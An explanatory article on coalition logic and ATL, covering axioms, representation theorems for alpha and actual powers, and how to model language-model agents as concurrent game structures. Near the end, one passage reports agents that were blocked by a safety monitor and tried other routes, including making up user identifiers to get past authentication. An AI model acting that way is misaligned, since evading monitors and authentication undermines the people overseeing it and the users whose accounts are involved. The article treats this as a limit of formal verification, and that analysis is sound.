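| independence | two | uncertain | no next state |
| determinism | one | certain | no next state |
| neverending interaction, independence | two | uncertain | loop |
| neverending interaction, determinism | one | certain | loop |
| independence, determinism | two | certain | no next state |
| all three | two | certain | loop |

Each class has its own logic, whose axioms are those of MCL plus the axiom for each constraint that the class keeps. These axioms are *complete*, meaning they are enough to derive every formula true throughout the class. Pauly had proved completeness for coalition logic, and Li and Ju for MCL. A later paper by Li and Ju covers the remaining six logics and proves all eight results by a single method.

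The proof also shows how powers combine in each logic. Suppose we know that certain coalitions can force certain goals, and we want to infer that coalition B can force ψ. Leaving aside premises that contradict one another, the possible inferences are:

- **With no constraints,** we can use at most one premise about a nonempty coalition, and that coalition must be part of B. We can also use any number of premises about the empty coalition, which describe what is certain to happen. We need at least one premise, since there might be no next state.
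- **Independence** lets us use premises about several coalitions at once, as long as no two of them share a member and all are part of B.
- **Neverending interaction** lets us infer without any premise that B can force a tautology.
- **Determinism** lets us draw a conclusion of the form "B can force ψ, or the grand coalition can force χ" when the goals in the premises imply only "ψ or χ".

MCL does not guarantee that separate groups can combine their powers, though they can in some models, as in the example with two masks.

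Li and Ju show that MCL allows no further inferences by building a model in which any other inference fails. Each premise gets its own action. When all the members of the premise's coalition choose that action, everyone else has to choose it too, so the coalition can force its goal. Similarly, one agent in the conditional model of the chair can be sure of sitting because the other has to stand.

The later proof needs a different construction for deterministic models. Each agent's action is a number, and some of these numbers refer to goals that the model must prevent certain coalitions from forcing. Adding those numbers and taking a remainder selects one such goal, which is then false in the next state. An agent outside a coalition can choose its number so that the total selects the coalition's goal. Chatterjee and colleagues used the same arithmetic to replace random outcomes with simultaneous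 choices.

The method reduces each formula to formulas with fewer nested coalition operators, so all eight logics are decidable. Li and Ju left open how hard the seven logics other than coalition logic are to decide, and left the temporal versions for later work. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) say in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* that another 2026 paper has since extended the work to the language of ATL.

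*Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics* proves that two further restrictions leave the valid formulas of each of the eight logics unchanged. One requires different joint actions of the grand coalition to have different outcomes. The other requires every state to have a single history, so that the model forms a tree.

### Powers without actions

Formulas of coalition logic don't mention actions, so we can also describe a model by listing what each coalition can bring about. There are two ways to do this:

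- An **alpha power** of a coalition is a set of states that contains every outcome of one of its available joint actions. It may also contain other states, so every larger set is an alpha power too.
- An **actual power** is exactly the set of outcomes of one available joint action.

For example, suppose the delegation mechanism for the two robots at the warehouse gate is broken, so that the gate closes whenever robot a delegates the decision, whatever robot b does.

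| | Delegation works | Delegation is broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha powers of a** | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} |
| **Actual powers of a** | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed} |

In the broken version, robot a no longer has an action that leaves both outcomes possible, so {open, closed} is an alpha power only because it is a superset of {closed}. Every coalition still has the same alpha powers in both versions, so coalition logic cannot distinguish them.

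In *Socially Friendly Coalition Logic*, the formula [A](φ; ψ₁, …, ψ_k) means that A has a joint action that guarantees φ while leaving the other agents able to bring about each of ψ₁, …, ψ_k. The logic can therefore distinguish delegation that works, where [a](⊤; open, closed) is true, from delegation that is broken, where it is false. Chen and colleagues report that a completeness proof exists for two agents, but the case of more agents is open.

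### Pauly's theorem and its correction

A *representation theorem* gives the conditions under which an assignment of powers to coalitions can come from a model with actions. It shows that every model produces an assignment that satisfies the conditions, and that every assignment that satisfies them comes from some model.

Pauly gave such a theorem for alpha powers in standard structures, with five conditions on the powers at each state:

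1. Any set that contains a power of a coalition is also a power of that coalition.
2. The empty set is not a power of any coalition.
3. The set of all states is a power of every coalition.
4. If X is a power of A, Y is a power of B, and A and B have no common member, then X ∩ Y is a power of A ∪ B.
5. If the empty coalition cannot keep the next state outside X, then X is a power of the grand coalition.

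The last two conditions correspond to superadditivity and to Pauly's law for determinism.

*Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* (Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, 2013) showed that the theorem is false for infinite sets of states. In one counterexample, the states are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and there is only one agent. The agent's powers are all the infinite sets, and the empty coalition's powers are all the sets that leave out only finitely many numbers. This assignment satisfies the five conditions.

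For example, the fourth holds because removing finitely many numbers from an infinite set leaves an infinite set. But no standard structure can produce these powers, because every action of a single agent has exactly one outcome in such a structure. The agent must therefore be able to force at least one set with a single member, and the assignment includes no such power.

The correction adds a sixth condition, that every power X of the grand coalition contains a state x for which {x} is also one of its powers. When there are finitely many states, this follows from the other five:

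1. Suppose X is a power of the grand coalition, but {x} is not a power for any x in X.
2. By the fifth condition, the empty coalition can keep the next state away from each x in X.
3. Applying the fourth condition finitely many times, the empty coalition can keep the next state outside X altogether.
4. Applying it once more, the grand coalition can force the next state to be both inside and outside X. The empty set is then a power, which the second condition forbids.

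With infinitely many states, step 3 may have to be applied infinitely many times, and the argument fails. The error did not affect coalition logic. Li and Ju note that Goranko and colleagues also showed that the original and corrected conditions give the same valid formulas.

### Representation without the constraints

Chen and colleagues cite earlier representation theorems for alpha powers for only two of the eight classes: the standard class and the class that drops only independence. For actual powers, they cite a result by van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist that can be adapted to standard structures with two agents, but it covers only what each agent can do alone.

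For exactly two agents, Chen and colleagues prove representation theorems for all eight classes and for both kinds of power. For actual powers, four conditions describe the general models:

- The empty coalition has at most one actual power.
- The empty set is not an actual power of any coalition.
- If A is part of B, every actual power of B lies inside some actual power of A.
- If A is part of B, every actual power of A is a union of actual powers of B.

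The laboratory with one mask illustrates the last condition. If Adam does nothing, four outcomes are possible, two if Bob also does nothing and two if Bob wears the mask.

Each constraint adds one condition. Neverending interaction requires every coalition to have at least one actual power at every state. Determinism requires each actual power of the grand coalition to contain exactly one state. Independence requires that if X and Y are actual powers of two coalitions with no common member, the combined coalition has an actual power that lies inside X ∩ Y.

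STIT logic suggests a simpler condition for independence, that X and Y overlap. Chen and colleagues show that this is too weak. Suppose two people carrying a piano must both turn left or both turn right. Turning left takes the piano into the hall, turning right takes it into the kitchen, and either way they may drop it. One person's choice to turn left and the other's choice to turn right share the outcome "dropped", but the two people cannot make those choices together.

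The overlap condition works in STIT because choices there are sets of whole histories. If a history belongs to two agents' choices, both agents make those choices in it. But a state that belongs to both agents' outcome sets may be one they can reach in two different ways.

With three or more agents, every general model still satisfies the four conditions, but some assignments that satisfy them don't come from any model. The conditions compare a coalition only with the larger coalitions that contain it. Three agents can also form coalitions that overlap without either containing the other, such as {a, b} and {b, c}. The powers of these coalitions have to come from a single set of joint actions, which the four conditions cannot ensure.

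*Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* extends the results to any finite number of agents, but less completely. For actual powers, it describes the four classes that don't require independence by placing conditions on *power profiles*, each of which assigns one actual power to every coalition. For alpha powers, the two-agent conditions for the same four classes carry over directly.

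It also has a theorem for actual powers in all eight classes, but the conditions refer to *indices*, which stand for abstract joint actions. This theorem is less informative because it describes powers using something close to the actions that a representation theorem is meant to remove.

| Agents | Powers | Classes covered | What the conditions describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly two | actual and alpha | all eight | powers |
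| any finite number | alpha | the standard class | powers |
| any finite number | alpha | the four without independence | powers |
| any finite number | actual | the four without independence | power profiles |
| any finite number | actual | all eight | indices |

Independence is the main obstacle with three or more agents. It requires profiles to fit together when separate coalitions combine their choices. The paper derives a natural condition of this kind on power profiles, but shows that some assignments satisfy it without coming from an independent model.

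Terminal states are easier to handle because no coalition has any power there and the other two constraints hold trivially. A theorem for a class that requires neverending interaction therefore extends to the matching class that doesn't, if we also allow states where every coalition's list of powers is empty. So for alpha powers and three or more agents, the results in the table cover every case except independence without determinism.

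### How closely the axioms match the constraints

When Li and Ju introduced MCL, they asked whether the three missing axioms correspond in a precise sense to the three constraints. Their later paper partly answers this using *frames*, which are models without their labelings. A formula *defines* a class of frames if the frames in that class are exactly those where the formula is true at every state under every labeling.

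The axiom ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⊤ is true in exactly the frames where A always has an available joint action, so it defines neverending interaction. The axioms for independence and determinism do not define their constraints, because each is also true in some frames that violate its constraint.

For independence, one such frame is the earlier example where two agents cannot carry out one of their four joint actions, but the other three have the same result. The axiom requires that whenever two coalitions with no common member each have an available joint action, the combined coalition has *some* available joint action whose outcomes are all outcomes of both original actions. This joint action need not be the combination of the original two.

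This is also the condition for independence in the two-agent theorem. With two agents, then, every frame in which the axiom is valid has the same actual powers as some independent frame, even if the original frame is not independent.

The determinism axiom requires every possible next state to be the only outcome of at least one joint action. Other joint actions can still have several outcomes. For example, in the version of the crossing where the vehicles never crash, either may get through first when both move.

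We can make this crossing deterministic without changing what any coalition can force. Suppose each vehicle has a fast and a slow way of moving. If both move, v1 gets through first when they choose the same speed, and v2 does when they choose different speeds. Each joint action now has one outcome, but neither vehicle can control which goes first when both move, because that depends equally on both speeds. The alpha powers are unchanged, so no formula of coalition logic can distinguish the two versions.

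The actual powers do change. In the original version, the two vehicles can both move and leave open which of them gets through. In the deterministic version, they lose this power because every joint action has only one possible outcome.

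## Fitting the model to AI agents

Companies now use language models as agents that call software tools, spend money and delegate tasks to other agents. Such an agent chooses among its available actions while others are also acting, as concurrent game structures describe. Yet researchers who verify language-model agents have hardly used them.

### Current practice

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. Only two verify systems with several agents. Both reduce the system to a single machine, and neither uses ATL. One checks a language model's division of tasks among factory robots by combining the robots into one automaton and looking for collisions and tasks done out of order. The other, AgentVerify, places the language model inside one finite-state machine as an oracle that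 may give any answer, and checks the machine with CTL.

Modeling all the robots as a single machine is enough to find out whether a collision can happen. But this model doesn't record which robot makes which choice, so we can't use it to determine whether one robot could avoid the collision whatever the others did.

When three of the review's authors repeated the search in September 2026, they agreed on 11 relevant works that were missing from the original 38. One was *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which appeared a month after the original search ended. It uses language models to turn plain-language requirements into formulas about what agents can bring about. Such translations need checking, because a well-formed one can still misstate what was intended. Dantas and colleagues cite a test on planning problems in which GPT-4o, a model from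 2024, produced well-formed descriptions 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its descriptions matched the intended problem.

Language models can also help search for strategies. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), they guide the search and a model checker tests the results. The paper uses a variant of ATL that allows only strategies simple enough for people to understand. Existing checkers for this variant go through the candidate strategies one by one, which becomes slow for larger coalitions.

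The AI agents that researchers model with concurrent game structures are usually not language models. Najib models warehouse robots, and Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli model the attackers and defenders of a network. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) is about an older kind of program with explicit beliefs and goals.

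Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, know of no work that applies this kind of verification to negotiation protocols between language-model agents. They point out that Agent2Agent, a standard adopted by more than 150 organisations, specifies how agents find one another and exchange messages, but not whether the resulting deals are efficient or resistant to manipulation. Their remedy is lighter than model checking and uses a program between the agents to check each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it.

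In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) studies agents that share memory and tools. An agent reads shared data, generates a response and then writes its result. Because generating the response takes time, another agent may change the data before the write. Khan defines four kinds of error that can arise this way and proves that a set of detectors finds them. The proofs cover what can go wrong when agents act at once, but not which outcomes any agent can guarantee.

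Dantas and colleagues overstate the difficulty of model checking for language-model agents. They note that ATL model checking is undecidable when agents have imperfect information and perfect memory, and they consider this the realistic case because the agents don't see one another's reasoning. But hidden reasoning affects how an agent will choose, which ATL treats as unknown anyway. For ATL, information is imperfect only if an agent cannot see part of the *state*, such as a record in another agent's memory that affects what happens next. Even then, claims about what a single agent can force remain decidable.

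Experimenters already build something close to a concurrent game structure when they want language models to move simultaneously. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), a coordinating program prompts each agent for its action in a separate session. When it has all the actions, it computes the result and reports back to every agent. The coordinator serves as the transition function. The order in which the agents answer doesn't matter, because none of them learns the others' choices until the round is over.

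### A payment and its cancellation

Suppose a payer agent has prepared a payment that an auditor agent can cancel. In the state "pending", the payer can Send or Wait, and the auditor can Cancel or Wait. If the payer sends and the auditor waits, the next state is "paid". If the auditor cancels and the payer waits, it is "cancelled". If both wait, it is still "pending". Assume for now that the payment service always works.

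An engineer wants to know whether the auditor can prevent payment in the next step:

⟨⟨auditor⟩⟩X ¬paid

The answer depends on what happens when the payer sends and the auditor cancels in the same step. The modeller has the same options as with the two agents and the single chair:

| If the payer sends and the auditor cancels | Can the auditor prevent payment? | Constraint that fails |
|---|---|---|
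| the cancellation takes priority | yes | none |
| the payment takes priority | no | none |
| either may take effect | no | determinism |
| an environment agent determines which takes effect | only together with the environment | none |
| the model excludes this combination | yes | independence |

Unlike the chair, a payment service has documentation. An engineer can look up which request takes priority, or test the service to find out. If the service handles requests in the order they arrive, and neither agent controls that order, the auditor cannot prevent payment.

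Excluding the combination makes the claim true only because the model then assumes, as with the chair, that the payer holds back whenever the auditor cancels. Nothing in the real system makes the payer do this. The exclusion also makes ⟨⟨payer⟩⟩X paid true, which contradicts the auditor's guarantee. That guarantee is useless because it fails in exactly the situation the auditor is there for.

A real lock could make the combination impossible, but then each agent can only *request* the lock, and the rule for granting it determines who succeeds. The modeller should include the request and the rule instead of deleting a row.

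Now suppose the service sometimes fails and leaves the payment pending. When the payer sends and the auditor waits, there are two possible next states, so the model is no longer deterministic. The answers about the auditor stay the same, since the service might still work. But if the model excludes the clash, the failures make that error harder to notice, because the payer can no longer guarantee payment and the obvious contradiction disappears. A less obvious contradiction remains, since the payer can still guarantee that the next state is not "cancelled" and the auditor can guarantee that it is.

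Adding an environment agent that decides whether the service fails makes the model deterministic again. But that agent could make the service fail every time, so ⟨⟨payer, auditor⟩⟩F paid is false. If the modeller knows the failure rate, probabilities give a more useful answer. For example, if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of failing and the auditor waits, the payer succeeds within two attempts with probability 0.9999.

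Finally, the task ends once the state is "paid" or "cancelled". If both states have the usual "do nothing" loop, ⟨⟨auditor⟩⟩X ¬paid is correctly true at "cancelled" and false at "paid".

The loop adds the assumption that nobody can ever prepare the payment again. If the payer can prepare it again, the modeller needs a transition from "cancelled" back to "pending". An auditor whose cancellations take priority can still prevent the state from ever becoming "paid", but it has to keep cancelling.

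### Sampling as a choice

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a sampling procedure picks one. The payer may therefore send the payment in one run and wait in another from the same state. This doesn't violate determinism, because sampling is part of how the agent chooses.

That holds only if the language model is one of the agents. Suppose the modeller instead lists the human operator, whose action is "give the task to the model". This action may or may not lead to a payment, so the randomness is now in the outcome rather than the choice, and determinism fails. AgentVerify's oracle similarly makes the language model's choices part of the machine.

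ATL leaves out the probabilities of an agent's choices. This omission is safe when the language model is an opponent, because a guarantee against it covers everything it might choose. The omission matters more when an agent needs to be unpredictable, like the vehicle that could cross almost safely by moving at random.

Language models are poor at randomizing their actions without help. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested them on a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. The models played the same action nearly every time, and usually did so even when told what probabilities to use. When they could see their past choices, they tended to alternate, fill quotas or repeat themselves. With a tool that generates random numbers, every model followed the prescribed probabilities closely, although some declined to use the tool as their own prize rose. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*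 (2025) found that prompting could make stronger models choose more randomly, but not weaker ones.

A modeller who assumes an agent uses a random strategy should check that the agent has a random number generator and uses it. It is best to treat the generator as part of the agent. If the model instead makes calling the generator a separate action, that action has several possible outcomes.

### Copies of one model

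Two copies of one language model cannot make different choices if they receive identical input and always pick the most probable token.

Suppose such copies drive the two vehicles at the crossing. At every step of every run, both move or both wait. The structure still includes the combinations in which only one moves, because independence of choices requires them.

Including them doesn't affect the claim that v1 can avoid a crash, because v1 can wait whatever v2 does. But ⟨⟨v1, v2⟩⟩F both, which means that the vehicles can work together to get across, is true only because one can move while the other waits, and identical copies never do this. A team of copies can therefore have an ability in the structure that it will never use.

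*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports experiments in which copies of a model played against each other. In games that reward matching choices, the copies tended to settle on the same action and did well. In games where they had to choose different actions, knowing they were copies didn't help and could push both towards the same action.

Deleting the combinations that never occur would confuse correlation with control. The only joint action left in which v1 waits would be (Skip, Skip), so v1 could "force" v2 to wait by waiting itself. The copies match because they have the same design and input, not because one acts on the other.

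Deleting the mixed combinations is also wrong for copies that match only most of the time, because they can still choose differently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) considers agents that know only that they gave the same responses 95% of the time in outside evaluations. The paper argues that agents with a shared decision-making module still should not reason as though their decisions were unrelated.

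Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, show how to represent that kind of reasoning without deleting anything. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suppose that suing gains a firm 1 and being sued costs it 100:

| | Other firm cooperates | Other firm sues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm cooperates** | 0 | −100 |
| **Firm sues** | 1 | −99 |

Suing is better by 1 whatever the other firm does. But suppose each firm believes that a decision to sue would have a 2% chance of leaking, and that the other firm would then sue too. The expected value of suing is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−99) = −1, so cooperating is better.

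To represent such beliefs, Halpern and Pass add a function that takes a state, a player and an alternative strategy, and gives the state that would result if the player switched to that strategy. The other players' strategies may be different in that state. *Translucent Players* (2016) notes that the usual definition of a best response is the special case where a player expects nobody else to change. If the players are copies of the same agent, the function could express a player's belief that, had it switched, its copies would have switched too.

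This changes which strategies count as rational. Li and colleagues compare two strategies against the same behaviour by the others, which rules out cooperating. Halpern and Pass rule out a strategy only if its best result is worse than the worst result of some other strategy. Cooperating passes this test because its best result, 0, is better than the worst result of suing, −99. All four combinations remain possible, so independence holds.

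The dependence can also be part of the rules of the game. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. One such program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of stable outcome a *program equilibrium* in 2004.

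In a concurrent game structure, the players' actions would be the programs, and the transition function would run them. Either player can submit any program, so the choices of program are independent even though the resulting actions depend on each other. The exception is a pair of programs that each wait for the other's answer and never stop, because their joint action has no outcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) therefore requires in its definitions that programs halt when run on each other.

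Language models can take part by writing the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models do this and found both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

When copies only need to act differently, simpler measures may be enough. A developer can give them different instructions, such as which vehicle goes first, or give them separate random number generators. Two copies that each toss a fair coin to choose between two actions will choose differently half the time.

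### Agents that stop and start

An operator may switch off one agent while others keep working. Like the vehicle that has already crossed, the switched-off agent then needs a single "do nothing" action. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) uses the same method for a game in which a runner moves through a network and a demon removes the network's links. In the turn-based version, the player whose turn it isn't has to "skip".

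The state has to record whether an agent is off, because an agent that is off cannot act in the next step, unlike one that is on and chooses to wait. Switching an agent off can also clash with other actions. If the operator switches the payer off in the same step that it sends a payment, the modeller again has to specify which action takes effect.

Agents that start new agents are harder to model, because the definition fixes the list of agents in advance. If a payer can start helpers that also send payments, the auditor may face opponents that aren't in the model. One solution is to list every agent that might exist and have each do nothing until another agent starts it, but the transition table then grows exponentially with the number of potential agents.

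De Masellis and Goranko (2019), in *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems*, avoid the large table by counting agents instead of naming them. Their models have an unlimited supply of potential agents, but only finitely many are present at any step. All agents have the same actions in a given state, always including an idle action, and the next state depends only on how many agents perform each action. The logic distinguishes agents the designer controls from those the designer doesn't. Its formulas express claims such as "n controlled agents can reach the goal against at most m uncontrolled agents".

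Suppose that a payment goes through if more agents approve it than reject it. Then n controlled agents can ensure payment against at most m uncontrolled ones exactly when n is greater than m. If the uncontrolled agents can start any number of copies, no fixed n is enough. The logic can express this too, because n and m can be variables.

These models still satisfy determinism, since each possible count leads to exactly one next state. But every agent has the same actions and the same influence, so the models can't represent agents with individual roles, such as a payer and an auditor with different permissions.

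### Actions that nobody listed

A choice set contains only the actions that the modeller thought of, so an ATL guarantee that holds "whatever the other agents do" covers only the actions in their choice sets. Those sets are more likely to be incomplete for language-model agents than for robots on a fixed track, because language-model agents can write code and combine tools in ways that the designer didn't foresee.

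Giving an opponent another action can destroy a coalition's guarantee but never create one, and the reverse is true for a member of the coalition. Two kinds of safety claim therefore depend on a complete list of the payer's actions: that the auditor can prevent payment, and that the payer cannot pay on its own. If the payer can also buy a gift card and the model omits that action, both claims may be false in reality although they are true in the model.

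Dantas and colleagues describe a test where agents found such routes. The agents handled customers' transactions, and a monitor blocked up to 94% of their unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, they tried others, including making up user identifiers to get past authentication. The test used two fairly small open-weight models, and no one has repeated it, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

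Complete lists are easier to get when developers fix the workflow in advance. AgentProof, a checker that Dantas and colleagues also cover, was tested on 18 such workflows. It found structural defects in 27% of them and violations of a human-approval rule in 55%, and it checked graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. But many agents plan as they work, so developers have no complete graph to check beforehand.

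A developer can instead *enforce* the list by making an agent act only through a program that accepts certain tool calls and rejects everything else. The choice set is then complete by design, but the inputs are still hard to model. A single action such as "log in with an identifier" covers countless possible identifiers, some genuine and some made up. A model that treats them all alike would miss the route that the agents took in the test. The modeller could add a catch-all action that might lead to any state, but then almost no guarantee would hold.

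### Repairs and their costs

Li and Ju mention the standard fixes for the first three features in the table. The other features are more typical of AI agents, and several of them cause problems even though all three constraints hold.

| Feature | Constraint strained | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents' actions clash | independence | treat the actions as attempts and include the rule that settles the clash | the modeller needs to know the rule |
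| A service may fail | determinism | add an environment agent or use probabilities | the environment counts as an opponent, and probabilities need data |
| The task ends | neverending interaction | add a "do nothing" loop | the model assumes that nothing can restart the task |
| A language model samples its output | none, if the language model is an agent | treat sampling as part of the choice | ATL ignores how likely each choice is |
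| Copies always choose alike | none, but independence keeps combinations that never occur | give the copies different roles or separate random number generators, or model their beliefs about one another | the developer has to change the agents, or the model needs more than a game structure |
| An operator switches an agent off | neverending interaction, which requires every agent to have an action | give the agent only "do nothing" | the state has to record which agents are off |
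| Agents start other agents | none, but the list of agents is fixed | list potential agents in advance, or count agents instead of naming them | the table becomes very large, or agents lose their separate roles |
| Agents find unlisted actions | none, but guarantees cover only listed actions | restrict agents to listed tool calls | the modeller still has to distinguish the relevant inputs |
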